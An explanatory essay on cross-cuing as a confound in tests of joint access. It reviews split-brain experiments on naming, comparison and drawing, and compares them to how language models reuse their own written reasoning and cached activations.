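# Cross-cuing through a system's own outputs as a confound in tests of joint access

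## What joint-access tests measure and how cross-cuing can fool them

A joint-access test checks whether two pieces of information are available together to one process inside a brain or a machine. The experimenter gives one piece to one part of the system and the other piece to a different part, then sets a task that needs both. Psychologists have run such tests on people with "split brains", whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to control epilepsy. The same logic applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In both settings, a correct answer may mean that the two pieces came together inside the system, or that one part produced an outward sign of what it held and another part perceived that sign.

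Suppose one part of a system receives the digit 4, another part receives the digit 7, and the task is to give the sum. If both digits reach a single process that can add, the answer is 11. But the part holding the 4 could also tap four times on a table, and the part holding the 7 could hear the taps, add, and answer 11. Someone who records only the answer cannot tell which happened. In the tapping case, the second part does end up with both digits, but it has the 4 only because the system perceived its own taps.

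Joint access means that two contents are available together to one process that can use both for reasoning, action or report. In cross-cuing (often spelled "cross-cueing"), one part of a system passes information to another through the system's own outward behaviour, which the second part perceives. A relay is any route by which one content leaves the system in an output and returns as input, where some process combines it with the other content. Philosophers disagree about whether such a loop could itself amount to joint access.

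The test requires a conjunctive report, which is an answer that can be right above chance only if both contents contributed to it. The exact sum of two digits meets this standard. If the experimenter draws each digit at random from 1 to 9, a part that holds only the 7 faces nine equally likely sums and will guess right one time in nine. That is no better than a guesser who holds neither digit and always answers 10. Whether the sum is greater than ten does not meet the standard, because a part with one digit can answer "yes" when its digit is high and "no" when it is low. It will be right about 75 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for a guesser who always answers "no", so the digits would appear to have been combined when they had not.

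Even a perfect conjunctive report shows only that both contents contributed to it, because a system that cues itself by tapping on the table can produce such a report as readily as a system with joint access.

### Access, experience and subjects

*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) gives a precise definition of joint access. A person has access to a mental state's content if that content is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Two states with accessible contents P and Q are "access-unified" if the conjunction, "P and Q", is also available in this way. For example, someone who sees a book while feeling a pain can report the two together, and can look in the book for a remedy.

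A person may have joint access to the book and the pain without ever mentioning them together. A test can only sample what the system does when prompted, so a failure may reflect a badly chosen task. Access to each content separately also does not guarantee access to the pair. Bayne and Chalmers describe an access bottleneck, in which P and Q can each reach speech only through a channel of limited capacity, and each nearly fills it. A person could then report either one on request but never both. A test of joint access therefore has to use a task that requires P and Q together, because asking for P on one trial and Q on the next would show only separate access.

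The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) separates access unity from a tighter relation, "representational unity". In its example, a driver named Mary sees a line of protesters crossing the road while a song plays on the radio. Mary does not seem to report the sight, then report the sound, and then infer that she has both. The conjunction is available to her as directly as either half. A relay seems to lack that directness, since the combining process must first perceive a cue and interpret it.

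Joint-access tests do not measure how anything feels. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished access consciousness, which is availability for use in reasoning and in guiding speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Each has a corresponding kind of unity. Two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have them together. Bayne and Chalmers argued that access unity can break down while phenomenal unity remains intact, and suggested that this might happen in split-brain patients, who would have one field of experience whose contents they can access singly but not jointly. Bayne later gave up that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his reasons was that failures of access remain the strongest behavioural evidence for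 divided experience, and a theory that sets them aside leaves the debate with little evidence.

Experimenters can run a joint-access test without settling that argument, because the test measures availability, which is defined by what a state can do inside a system. The concept applies even to the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that functions like a person but feels nothing. For the same reason, an experimenter can test a language model without first deciding whether it has experiences.

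Joint access also differs from what philosophers call subject unity, which holds when two experiences belong to one subject. Subject unity is the central issue in *Split-Brain*, a joint review of the evidence on these patients by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), which considers whether the patient's brain contains one first-person perspective or two. A joint-access test cannot settle that alone, because one subject may lack joint access, as in the reading that Bayne gave up, and two subjects can produce a conjunctive report between them. For example, two people in separate rooms, each given one digit, can reliably report the sum if they have a telephone, without sharing a mind.

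### How an experimenter keeps a stimulus in one hemisphere

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, with roughly 200 million of them. In a callosotomy, a surgeon cuts all or part of it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Surgeons performed most of these operations in the 1960s and still perform modified versions as a last resort. In some patients, the surgeon also cut the smaller bundles that link the hemispheres. The term "split brain" is a slight exaggeration, because the structures beneath the cortex, the brain's outer layer, remain intact in every patient, and some of them carry signals from one side to the other.

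The tests rely on how the eyes connect to the brain. Each eye sends signals to both hemispheres, with the division running down the middle of the retina. Light from the left of the point a person is looking at lands on the right half of both retinas. In the left eye, that half is nearer the nose, and its fibres cross to the other side of the brain at a junction called the optic chiasm. In the right eye, it is nearer the temple, and its fibres stay on their own side. Both sets of fibres therefore reach the right hemisphere. Similarly, whatever lies to the right of that point goes to the left hemisphere. In an intact brain, the callosum then shares the information between the hemispheres within milliseconds, so the division makes no difference to daily life.

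A patient whose callosum has been cut can still get a picture into both hemispheres by moving her eyes, so the experimenter asks her to stare at a central mark and flashes the picture to one side of it. An eye movement towards an unexpected stimulus can begin about 150 milliseconds after the stimulus appears, so current advice is to limit the flash to about 180 milliseconds. The inner edge of the picture should also be at least 2.5 degrees from the mark, because the very centre of vision may feed both hemispheres. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) puts the flashes in the early human experiments at about 250 milliseconds. If that figure is right, a quick glance could sometimes have let the picture into the wrong hemisphere.

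In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If the word TAXABLE is flashed with TAX to the left of the mark and ABLE to the right, a split-brain patient will say that the word is "able". When asked to write it with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, the patient typically writes "tax". The information about TAX has reached the right hemisphere, which can guide the hand but cannot produce speech, and the fibres that would have carried it to the left hemisphere are gone. Similarly, the patient can name an unseen object in the right hand but not one in the left. This breakdown is usually called *disconnection syndrome*. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) explains that it appears on tasks that confine both the sensory input and the motor output to a single hemisphere.

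Patients in the early studies often said that they had seen "nothing" on the left. De Haan and colleagues point out that the patients may have meant only that they could not identify the stimulus or find its name. The naming failure is good evidence that the stimulus's identity was not available for speech, but the speaking hemisphere may still have had some information about the stimulus.

A conjunctive report would be "taxable", not "tax" or "able" alone. If a patient says "taxable", the brain may have combined the two halves of the word internally, perhaps through connections beneath the cortex. But both hemispheres can also perceive what the body does. If the left hand writes TAX on paper in plain view, the speaking hemisphere can read it, add ABLE and say the whole word. Patients have cued themselves through writing, speech and movement. De Haan and colleagues also mention movements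 of the eyes or facial muscles that may be too small for an onlooker to notice.

The amount of information a cue must carry depends on how many answers are possible. A string of *n* yes-or-no signals can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. If the patient knows that the stimulus is one of two familiar items, one signal, such as a twitch or its absence, is enough to identify it. Identifying one of eight items takes three such signals, and identifying an arbitrary word from a list of 10,000 takes fourteen. A test with a short list of familiar stimuli is therefore the easiest kind to pass by cross-cuing.

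### How a language model takes in its own output

A language model's output is fed back to it as input by design, though the model has no hemispheres for surgery to separate.

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at each position using those at earlier positions, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a selection rule picks one. Each run through the layers is called a single pass, or forward pass, and yields one token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is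 complete.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is intermediate text that the model produces this way before its answer. "What is the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands?" is a two-fact question, because answering it requires combining two separately stored facts, the mountain's location and that country's capital. A model that reasons in writing can first produce "Mount Fuji is in Japan". Later passes then take in "Japan" as part of their input, and the model produces "Tokyo". The first fact has gone out as text and come back in, like the word on the patient's sheet of paper.

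A model that gives an immediate answer, with no written reasoning before it, has no such sheet of paper. If "Tokyo" is a single token, the model has to get from the question to the city in one pass. (It may also get there by a shortcut. Mount Fuji and Tokyo turn up together so often in ordinary text that a model could have learned the association directly, and then "Tokyo" is not a conjunctive report at all.)

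Caching complicates the analogy with the patient. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the software stores some of the numbers that each layer computed at earlier positions. Later passes read these cached activations directly, so they can receive information that appears nowhere in the words. The choice of one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the cache holds hundreds or thousands of numbers for every layer at every position. When "Tokyo" follows "Japan", the model may therefore have used the word "Japan" or the cached activations behind it.

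The cache is also limited. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer can read only what the model stored for that same layer at earlier positions. Results from the upper layers at one position can reach the lower layers at the next only through the token the model selected, which is processed from the bottom layer up. A chain of steps too long for the stack of layers must therefore pass through the text, much as information confined to the right hemisphere may need a hand or eye movement to reach the left.

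A correct conjunctive report, from a patient or a model, does not show which route the information took. The patient who says "taxable" may have used nerve fibres that the surgeon spared, or glimpsed her own handwriting. The model that answers "Tokyo" may have combined the facts within one pass, drawn on cached activations, or read its own sentence back. An experimenter can distinguish these routes only by disrupting one and checking whether the answer stays the same, for example by hiding the patient's left hand from her view or changing "Japan" to "Peru" in the model's text.

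## Patients who named things their speaking hemisphere had not seen

At first, split-brain patients could not name anything shown to the left of the fixation mark, where only the right hemisphere could see it. Some of them later gave correct answers. *The Split Brain in Man*, a 1967 *Scientific American* article by the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga, explains how one patient did this. Gazzaniga flashed a red or a green light to the patient's right hemisphere and asked for the colour. The left hemisphere had not seen the light and could only guess, so the first answers were right about half the time. The score improved when Gazzaniga allowed a second guess.

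If the light was red and the patient happened to say "red", he kept to that answer. If he said "green", he frowned, shook his head and changed his answer to red. On Gazzaniga's account, the steps were these:

1. Input: the red light reaches the right hemisphere.
2. Output: the left hemisphere guesses aloud, "green".
3. Input: the right hemisphere hears the word and recognises that it is wrong.
4. Output: the right hemisphere sets off a frown and a shake of the head.
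5. Input: the left hemisphere feels the movement and takes it as a sign of a wrong guess.
6. Output: the left hemisphere says "red".

Only the right hemisphere had both seen the light and heard the spoken guess, so it made the comparison. The left hemisphere learned only that its guess was wrong, which was enough to identify the colour because there was only one other option. A still head was also a cue, since it meant that the guess was right.

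Naming a light does not test joint access, because it involves only one content. But a speaking hemisphere that can learn from a head shake what the right hemisphere saw could combine that with something it saw itself, and so pass a joint-access test by relay.

### How much a yes-or-no cue can carry

A yes-or-no cue carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one of *N* equally likely items takes log₂ *N* bits, which is one bit for two items and three bits for eight.

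Suppose Gazzaniga had used eight colours. The patient's first guess would be right one time in eight. If it was wrong, the head shake would rule out that colour, and the second guess would be right one time in seven. The patient's final score would be 1/8 + (7/8 × 1/7), or 25 per cent. With *N* colours the score would be 2/*N*. No other use of one yes-or-no cue can do better, because a hemisphere that can receive only two different signals can choose between only two answers. With *k* such cues the maximum is 2ᵏ/*N*, up to 100 per cent. One cue therefore allows a perfect score with two colours, but with eight colours the maximum is 25 per cent with one cue, 50 with two and 100 with three.

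Three cues are enough for eight items only if the hemispheres share an efficient code, such as halving the list each time. Counting is slower but needs no such code. Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard reported in 1971 that a patient known as L.B. could name digits shown to his right hemisphere, but took longer over the higher ones. They concluded that he was counting silently until he reached the correct digit. It is less clear how he knew when to stop. His right hemisphere may have tensed a muscle, which would be cross-cuing, or a nerve signal may have passed between the hemispheres beneath the cortex without any outward cue. The response times would look much the same in either case.

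### Set size and delay in four patients

Johnson (1980), in *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects*, tested L.B. and three other patients, N.G., A.A. and R.Y., 12 to 15 years after surgeons cut the corpus callosum and the smaller fiber bundles in the forebrain. Digits and letters appeared for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement to help. The patients kept their hands apart and out of sight beneath the viewing box.

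L.B. named 92 per cent of left-field digits from a set of seven and 88 per cent of letters from a set of eight. A.A. named 94 per cent of digits from the set of seven. But with only two letters, he scored 18 per cent until Johnson told him how many letters there were, or which ones. He then scored 78 per cent. N.G. named 13 per cent of digits from the set of seven, where guessing would give 14 per cent. She succeeded when there were only two digits, but not when there were only two letters. R.Y. never did better than chance.

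All four patients took longer to name things shown on the left. With seven digits, L.B. averaged 1,320 milliseconds on the left and 650 on the right, and N.G. averaged 1,260 and 600. Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues (1995) reviewed this work in *The Emergence of the Capacity to Name Left Visual Field Stimuli* and reported that answers generally took 1.5 to 2 times as long for things on the left. People with an intact callosum showed no such gap, nor did a patient whose surgeon had left the rear of the callosum, where the visual fibres cross, uncut.

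Cross-cuing should delay the answer, because a movement takes time to make and perceive. But the delay disappeared when Johnson asked the patients to say whether a digit was odd or even, or whether it was above or below five. L.B. classified every digit on the left correctly, and took 915 milliseconds, compared with 880 on the right. N.G. scored 86 per cent and was slightly faster on the left. The times varied enough to hide the delay from a brief nerve signal, but probably not from a movement and a reaction to it, and certainly not from a spoken guess followed by a head shake. Johnson suggested that the right hemisphere sorted the digit into one of two classes and sent a plus-or-minus signal through the midbrain, but could not rule out that the right hemisphere spoke the answer itself. Either way, a patient can apparently pass a two-choice test without cross-cuing, so a small set of possible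 answers makes cross-cuing easy but does not prove that it happened.

Johnson thought cross-cuing was very unlikely to explain the naming. Most of the sets were too large for a simple cue, and he found no sign that patients took longer to name higher digits, as they would if they were counting. He also pointed out that a signal that let N.G. tell two digits apart should have worked for two letters as well.

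Myers (1984), in *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere*, weakened that last point. He tested L.B. and N.G. with their eyes turned as far to the side as they would go, so he could show a stimulus for a few seconds without an eye movement bringing it into the other hemisphere's view. N.G. failed even with two items when she had not seen them beforehand. After she had seen the items and rehearsed their names, she scored 100 per cent when there were two possible digits, 62 per cent with three and 29 per cent with eight. The ceilings for a single yes-or-no cue are 100, 67 and 25 per cent.

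With two letters, N.G. gave the wrong member of the pair on 96 per cent of trials in one condition. Being wrong that often on a two-item test takes as much information as being right that often, so her left hemisphere was evidently receiving a signal that reliably distinguished the letters, but it had matched the signal to the wrong names. If her right hemisphere had been naming what it saw, there would be no reason for the names to be swapped. Still, one bit may be too little to explain everything N.G. did. In another run she correctly named 42 per cent of digits from a set of eight, a score that guessing with a one-bit cue would rarely produce.

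### J.W. and the unannounced nine

Surgeons cut J.W.'s corpus callosum in 1979, and he began to name left-field stimuli much later. In 1987 he could name the digits 1 and 2, but his score fell to about 50 per cent when any of four digits could appear, which is the highest score that one yes-or-no cue allows. Baynes and colleagues retested him after late 1990, when he had unexpectedly begun to name pictures in his left visual field. They used an eye tracker that moved the image with his gaze so that it reached only one hemisphere.

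| Digits in the set | Ceiling with one cue | Ceiling with two cues | N.G., tested by Myers | J.W., tested by Baynes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 62% | 88% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | – | 82% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | – | 60% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | – | 56% |
| 7 | 29% | 57% | – | 45% |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 29% | 58% |

J.W.'s scores had improved well beyond what one bit would allow, to roughly what two bits would. He scored 58 per cent on eight digits over 64 trials, which is within chance variation of the 50 per cent expected from two bits. He answered quickly and without effort, and an observer could easily have concluded that his right hemisphere had learned to talk.

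The experimenters then replaced the 2 with a 9 on the left side only, without telling him. Across 68 such trials J.W. never said "nine". He always named a digit from the announced set, and his accuracy on the other digits stayed about the same. In a final run with only 8s and 9s, he scored 85 per cent on the left, so his right hemisphere could tell a 9 from an 8. The speaking hemisphere seems to have been choosing from a list of expected answers, with some help from the right hemisphere. J.W. did sense that something was different, and twice suggested that the screen was showing two digits at once.

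He almost always named 1 correctly, did fairly well on 4 and 5, and did poorly on 6, 7 and 8. Of 32 sevens, he called nine "four" and seven "five". Baynes and colleagues suggested that his right hemisphere was making tiny movements of the fingers of his right hand to help the speaking hemisphere, one finger per digit, with the fourth and fifth fingers standing for any high digit. This is anatomically possible because each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. However, the experimenters had been watching his hands and saw no signal, so the suggestion rests only on his errors.

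A finger code would not explain J.W.'s picture naming. He named 26 of 100 line drawings when they stayed in view for five seconds, and about a quarter when they appeared for 150 milliseconds. Even if his left hemisphere had all 100 drawings in mind, naming 26 different ones correctly would take at least 26 distinguishable signals, or five yes-or-no cues per trial. When the printed word "dog" appeared on his left, he said "dog" and, when asked for more, said that it looked like a hound dog. His speaking hemisphere apparently did not know that the stimulus had been a word, as if it had received the answer and made up a picture to match. Baynes and colleagues concluded that J.W.'s right hemisphere had gained some control of speech, and that he also used cross-cuing when the set was small and predictable.

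The experimenters tried to confirm the first half of this with a secret word. They told J.W. to say a substitute, such as "book", whenever he saw the next word on the screen, and then showed that word only to his right hemisphere. When it appeared again in his left visual field, he said the substitute 55 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for other left-field words. The experimenters argued that a cue would have produced a higher rate, since it only had to mark one item, but this argument is not strong because an unreliable cue would produce the same figures.

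### Right-hemisphere speech and transfer below the cortex

If the right hemisphere is speaking, the answer shows nothing about what the left hemisphere knows. Myers tested whether this was happening by asking for a rhyme instead of a name. Earlier tests had shown that these patients' right hemispheres could not even recognise rhymes, so a good rhyme had to come from the left. L.B. rhymed correctly on 22 of 24 trials with eight digits, and N.G. on 18 of 24 with two. Myers also had the patients point to the matching digit in an array that only the left hemisphere could see. With eight digits, N.G. pointed correctly 42 per cent of the time, the same as her score for naming them aloud. The left hemisphere therefore did obtain information about the digit in these two patients.

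That leaves transfer below the cortex, in which nerve signals cross through the brainstem or midbrain, and cross-cuing. Myers favoured transfer because he saw no cues, and described what crossed as vague, like having a word on the tip of the tongue. L.B. failed on all 24 trials when naming drawings of household objects he had not seen before. Once he had seen the eight drawings in free view, he named every one. He seemed to run through the options until one "sticks out", a strategy that needs only a faint feeling of recognition but would work just as well with a faint twitch. Both routes carry little information and work best with a short, familiar list, so falling scores in larger sets cannot distinguish them. A general delay cannot distinguish them either, since Baynes and colleagues attributed it either to transfer or to a right hemisphere that is slow to start speaking.

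Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, accepted that limited transfer occurred in one patient. He could say whether his right hemisphere had seen a 1 or a 2, but only when there were two possible responses and he knew what they were. They also raised the possibility of spared fibres, which brain scans have found in some patients whose surgeons intended a complete cut. This may matter for L.B., whose results are central to the debate. Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994) reported in *The disconnection syndrome* that two of his three scans showed a small patch of filmy material near the rear of the callosum, although the most recent showed a complete cut.

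Outward cues differ from all of these in that an experimenter can block them, though the naming studies only partly achieved this.

### From naming to comparing

Some patients who could name a stimulus in the left visual field could not compare it with one in the right. The patient of Funnell and colleagues who could tell a 1 from a 2 could not match stimuli across the two fields. J.W. could judge whether two letter strings looked alike when both were in the same field, with 77 per cent correct on the left and 69 on the right, but with one string on each side he scored 55 per cent, which is not reliably above chance. Johnson found that L.B. could name two stimuli, one on each side, but could not say beforehand whether they were the same. Johnson took this as a sign that each hemisphere was naming its own item. N.G., by contrast, could compare two stimuli but could not name the one on the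 left. When Myers later tested L.B., L.B. made 18 correct comparisons out of 24 and remarked that he first had to identify both letters. That sounds more like a series of steps than like having both letters available together from the start.

Seymour and colleagues asked J.W. and two other patients whether two digits were the same. Half the pairs matched, so knowing one digit did not help, and a correct answer was a conjunctive report. When the digits were in different visual fields, J.W. scored 48 per cent with his right hand and 54 per cent with his left, both at chance. He scored between 87 and 99 per cent when both digits were in one field. A second patient, V.P., did no better than J.W. across the fields. The third could not do the task even when both digits were on her left, so her results provide little evidence.

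In another version the patients chose the larger digit. Seymour and colleagues noted that, with digits from 1 to 9, a patient who sees only one digit can score 78 per cent by judging whether it is high or low. J.W. scored 73 per cent with one hand and 78 with the other, but fell to 49 and 56 when this strategy no longer helped. Earlier reports that L.B. and N.G. could make this judgement across the midline may therefore reflect one hemisphere using this strategy on a single digit, rather than joint access or a relay.

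### What the experimenters did about cues

A cue must carry more information when the set of possible items is large or unknown to the patient. Johnson used up to eight items and sometimes included an unexpected one, such as a letter among digits. L.B. named the unexpected items correctly, with audible disbelief, which a cue tied to a short list could hardly explain. Once, however, he drew the item with his right hand before naming it, so the movement may have conveyed the shape to his speaking hemisphere. A large set also does not prevent cross-cuing in a same-or-different test. If the patient says "seven" aloud, the right hemisphere can hear it and shake the head if its own digit differs, and this gives the answer in a single bit however many digits are in the set.

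Requiring one fast response rules out the kind of cuing seen in Gazzaniga's light test, where the cue came only after a wrong guess. Most of Johnson's answers came within a second and a half. Baynes and colleagues describe a 1968 study in which L.B. named six of eight left-field items, but only about 20 seconds after exposures of five seconds or more, which left ample time for several rounds of cuing. Myers allowed immediate spoken corrections, though he recorded them as such, so his tests did not fully rule out cuing after a wrong guess.

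The other controls limited bodily cues. Johnson hid the patients' hands and kept them apart to prevent signaling between the hemispheres by sight or touch, but a patient can still feel his own finger move. Myers kept the hands in plain view, watched the face and eyes as well, and discarded and repeated any trial with an odd movement or an extra delay. Discarding these trials removes cues that an observer can see, but also some of the slow answers that would have been evidence of a relay. Baynes and colleagues had J.W. hold a bite bar in most of their tests to limit silent speech. Similar doubts about hidden cues arose in 2017, in a dispute over patients who responded to stimuli anywhere in the visual field.

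None of these measures lets the patient act freely while hiding the result from him. A frown or a twitch is hard to hide because the patient feels it as he makes it, but marks on paper are much easier to hide, as experimenters found when they asked J.W. to draw.

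## Two words joined on paper in a split-brain patient's drawings

A drawing can carry far more information than a frown or a twitch. A long list of possible stimuli defeats a yes-or-no cue, but it gives little protection against a recognisable sketch, which can pick out one object from thousands. Alan Kingstone and Michael Gazzaniga encountered this problem in a 1995 study, when they nearly concluded from J.W.'s drawings that his hemispheres could still share the meanings of words.

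According to Funnell and colleagues, some researchers had reported that a stimulus's meaning could cross between the hemispheres beneath the cortex even when its appearance could not. A scan had confirmed that J.W.'s callosum was completely cut, so any transfer would have had to happen beneath the cortex. Kingstone and Gazzaniga showed him two words at once, one on each side of the central mark. They then gave him a pad and pen and asked him to draw what he had seen.

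Gazzaniga described the best-known trial in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). One hemisphere received the word "bow" and the other "arrow", and the patient drew a bow and arrow. One hemisphere seemed to have obtained both words and directed the hand to draw them together. J.W. produced many such combined drawings from pairs such as "tooth" and "brush".

### Why a bow and arrow proves little

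Gazzaniga eventually concluded that the two words had been combined on the paper, not in the brain. One hemisphere drew the bow, then the other took control of the same hand and drew the arrow on top. Neither needed access to the other's word. The result would look like a bow and arrow either way, so the drawing was about as likely on this account as on the theory that one hemisphere had both words, and it could not favour either.

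A single hemisphere might also draw both objects by association. Someone who has read only "arrow", for example, may well add a bow. Discover's *the last of the split brain patients* repeats one of Gazzaniga's favourite examples, in which "smile" went to the right hemisphere, "face" went to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The hemispheres may have taken turns, but people often draw smiling faces, so the left hemisphere could have produced the whole picture from "face" alone, in which case the drawing was not a conjunctive report.

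Funnell and colleagues say that J.W. drew many more combined pictures when he could see the paper than when he could not, which suggests that his drawings depended on the page. If both words had reached one hemisphere, that hemisphere would still have known what to draw without seeing the paper. If the hemispheres were taking turns, the second could use the sight of the first drawing to place its own, or as a prompt to add something. The evidence is not conclusive, because drawing without seeing the paper is hard for anyone, and a person with an intact brain might also produce fewer recognisable combinations that way.

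### Pairs with a different meaning together

Kingstone and Gazzaniga needed words whose combined meaning would look different from two separate drawings, such as "sky" and "scraper." Two hemispheres taking turns would draw a sky and a scraping tool, while a hemisphere with both words could draw a tall building. The patient drew a sky over a comb-like scraper.

Kingstone and Gazzaniga did the same with "hot" and "dog". Miller and Kingstone (2005), in *Taking the high road on subcortical transfer*, report that the patient drew such pairs literally, for example as a dog panting in the heat. He never drew what they call the emergent object, which the two words name together but neither names alone. Here it would have been a frankfurter in a bun. Kingstone and Gazzaniga also chose pairs in which neither word suggested the compound, such as "break" and "fast", to make it harder to succeed by association.

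The panting dog is a less clear case than the sky and scraper. If the dog was panting because of the heat, whichever hemisphere drew it may have taken account of the other word, perhaps by looking at a sun already on the page. But people often draw dogs with their tongues out, and an observer who sees one beside a sun will naturally say it is hot. Funnell and colleagues say more starkly that J.W. never combined information from the two visual fields on the emergent pairs. That is true of the compounds, but a drawing of a dog in the heat does put both words into one scene.

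These accounts say that the patient "never" drew the emergent object but do not give the number of trials, which matters because a short run of failures is weak evidence that something cannot happen. If he had failed on all of 10 trials, his true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 30 failures in 30 trials, the limit would be about 10 per cent.

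Failure on an emergent pair is also less informative than success. Someone who draws a skyscraper after seeing "sky" and "scraper" on opposite sides has very probably used both words, but someone who draws a sky and a scraper may also have had both words available together and taken them literally, especially after being asked to draw what he saw. The experimenters therefore needed to know whether a split-brain patient would draw the compound when one hemisphere had both words.

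### Both words to one hemisphere

Gazzaniga tested this by flashing "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere. The left hand drew a rifle, not an arm on fire. The right hemisphere could therefore combine two words into a new meaning and draw it when asked for a picture. This makes it less likely that the sky and scraper were drawn because of a literal reading of the instructions or a general inability to form compounds.

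The second possibility was a real concern because J.W.'s right hemisphere, as Baynes and colleagues describe it, could understand spoken and written words but had a limited grasp of speech sounds and grammar. It might recognise "sky" and "scraper" separately without knowing what they mean together. Without the rifle, a language problem could have explained the failure across hemispheres.

"Fire" and "arm" are not a close match for "sky" and "scraper" as a control, though. "Fire" and "arm" appeared one after the other, which may have helped the right hemisphere read them as one word, while J.W.'s pairs appeared simultaneously. "Fire" can also mean to shoot, and "arm" can mean a weapon, so either word alone might have suggested a gun. A stricter control would show the same pairs with the same timing in three conditions: both words to the left hemisphere, both to the right, and one to each.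 If the patient drew skyscrapers in the first two conditions but not the third, the only difference that could explain this would be whether the words had to cross between hemispheres.

### Two hemispheres with one pen

The explanation that the hemispheres took turns also had a problem, because J.W. had drawn both words with one hand and, on the textbook view, each hemisphere controls only the opposite hand. The 1998 article in Scientific American itself states that only the opposite hemisphere can direct the hand and fingers, although both can control the muscles of either upper arm. If that were strictly true, one hemisphere would have had to draw the whole picture, including the object named by a word it had not seen.

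Miller and Kingstone tested this directly and found that each hemisphere could draw words with either hand, including the one on its own side of the body. A single hand can therefore draw a bow for one hemisphere and an arrow for the other, without the hemispheres exchanging the words. They warned that this ability can create the illusion that complex information has crossed between the hemispheres beneath the cortex.

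Their finding shows that the hemispheres could have taken turns, not that they did so on any particular trial. Still, combined with the literal drawings, it leaves little reason to think that the words were joined inside J.W.'s brain. It also weakens the common assumption in split-brain research that the hand a patient uses shows which hemisphere is answering. The finding matters less for the rifle drawing, because both words had gone to the right hemisphere, whichever hemisphere was moving the hand.

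### When the other hemisphere reads the drawing

When two hemispheres take turns drawing on the same page, the experimenter who looks at the finished drawing may be the only one who combines their words. Neither hemisphere has to take in what the other drew, so this is not a relay in the full sense. J.W.'s speaking hemisphere could have drawn its arrow without working out why there was a bow underneath.

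A relay begins if one hemisphere sees the other's drawing and uses it. 1cademy's *Naming an Object via External Cues in Split-Brain Patients*, a summary of a psychology textbook, describes the simplest case. A patient who cannot name a picture shown to the right hemisphere draws it with the left hand, and can name the object once the speaking hemisphere sees the drawing.

The speaking hemisphere can see the drawing, which may differ from the original stimulus. In a filmed demonstration described by de Haan and colleagues, a patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His spoken comments showed that he had no idea why. His speaking hemisphere could see the hat but would have had to guess that it stood for Texas. In another exchange, transcribed in Multimedia-English's *Split brain behavioral experiment*, Joe said that he had drawn a car but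 had seen "wheel", so he could name his drawing without taking it for what had been on the screen.

A relay of this kind could defeat even an emergent pair. Suppose the right hemisphere reads "sky" and draws clouds. The speaking hemisphere, which has read "scraper", sees the clouds, thinks of a skyscraper and draws a tall building. The answer would be a genuine conjunctive report, and one hemisphere would have worked out the combined meaning, but only after reading half of it from the page. The choice of words and the visibility of the paper therefore control for different things:

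| How the words might come together | Bow and arrow, paper visible | Bow and arrow, paper hidden | Sky and scraper, paper visible | Sky and scraper, paper hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hemispheres take turns drawing | Can succeed | Can succeed, but less neatly | Fails | Fails |
| One hemisphere reads the other's drawing | Can succeed | Fails | Can succeed | Fails |
| Both words reach one hemisphere inside the brain | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |

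Only success in the last column rules out both taking turns and reading the page. Even then, a patient might feel the shape his arm is tracing.

### A patient who drew the compound

Another patient, V.P., did draw emergent objects. In *Insights into the functional specificity of the human corpus callosum*, Funnell and colleagues (2000) report that surgeons operated on her at the age of 27, intending to cut the whole callosum, but a later scan showed surviving fibres at its front and rear ends. The researchers gave her word pairs like those J.W. had failed to combine, and monitored her eyes to ensure that each hemisphere saw only one word. They report that she drew the compound on every trial, including breakfast, a cockpit and a home run, although they wrote in a caption only that she did so "frequently".

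V.P.'s success shows that the task can be done, and that someone shown words on opposite sides may naturally draw the compound. Funnell and colleagues attributed her success to her surviving fibres, since J.W. had none and showed no transfer on the same kind of task. They also considered whether her right hemisphere might be cuing the left through silent speech, which should have helped her detect rhymes whether or not the words looked alike. But in an earlier test of rhyming with words on opposite sides, she was right 77 per cent of the time when the words both looked and sounded alike, as with "look" and "book", and scored at chance when they only sounded alike, as with "rule" and "tool".

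Her other results are harder to explain. When objects appeared on opposite sides, she could not tell whether they differed in colour, size, shape or number. She was also at chance when comparing words across the two fields, even words that sounded quite different. A process that had access to both "head" and "stone", and could think of a headstone, should also have been able to tell that the two words were different. Funnell and colleagues suggested that the front fibres carried some information about meaning, and the rear fibres only degraded information about appearance.

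Another possible explanation is that V.P. combined the words through the drawing itself. Drawing was the only one of these tasks in which one hemisphere could leave something on a page for the other to see. She might have started to draw a head, recognised it with the hemisphere that had read "stone", and gone on to draw a headstone. Funnell and colleagues describe monitoring her eyes but do not mention hiding the paper. The surviving fibres are still the more likely explanation, because J.W. did not manage to combine emergent pairs through his drawings, and V.P.'s partial success with rhymes suggests that some information did cross. Repeating the task with the paper out of sight would help to decide between the two explanations.

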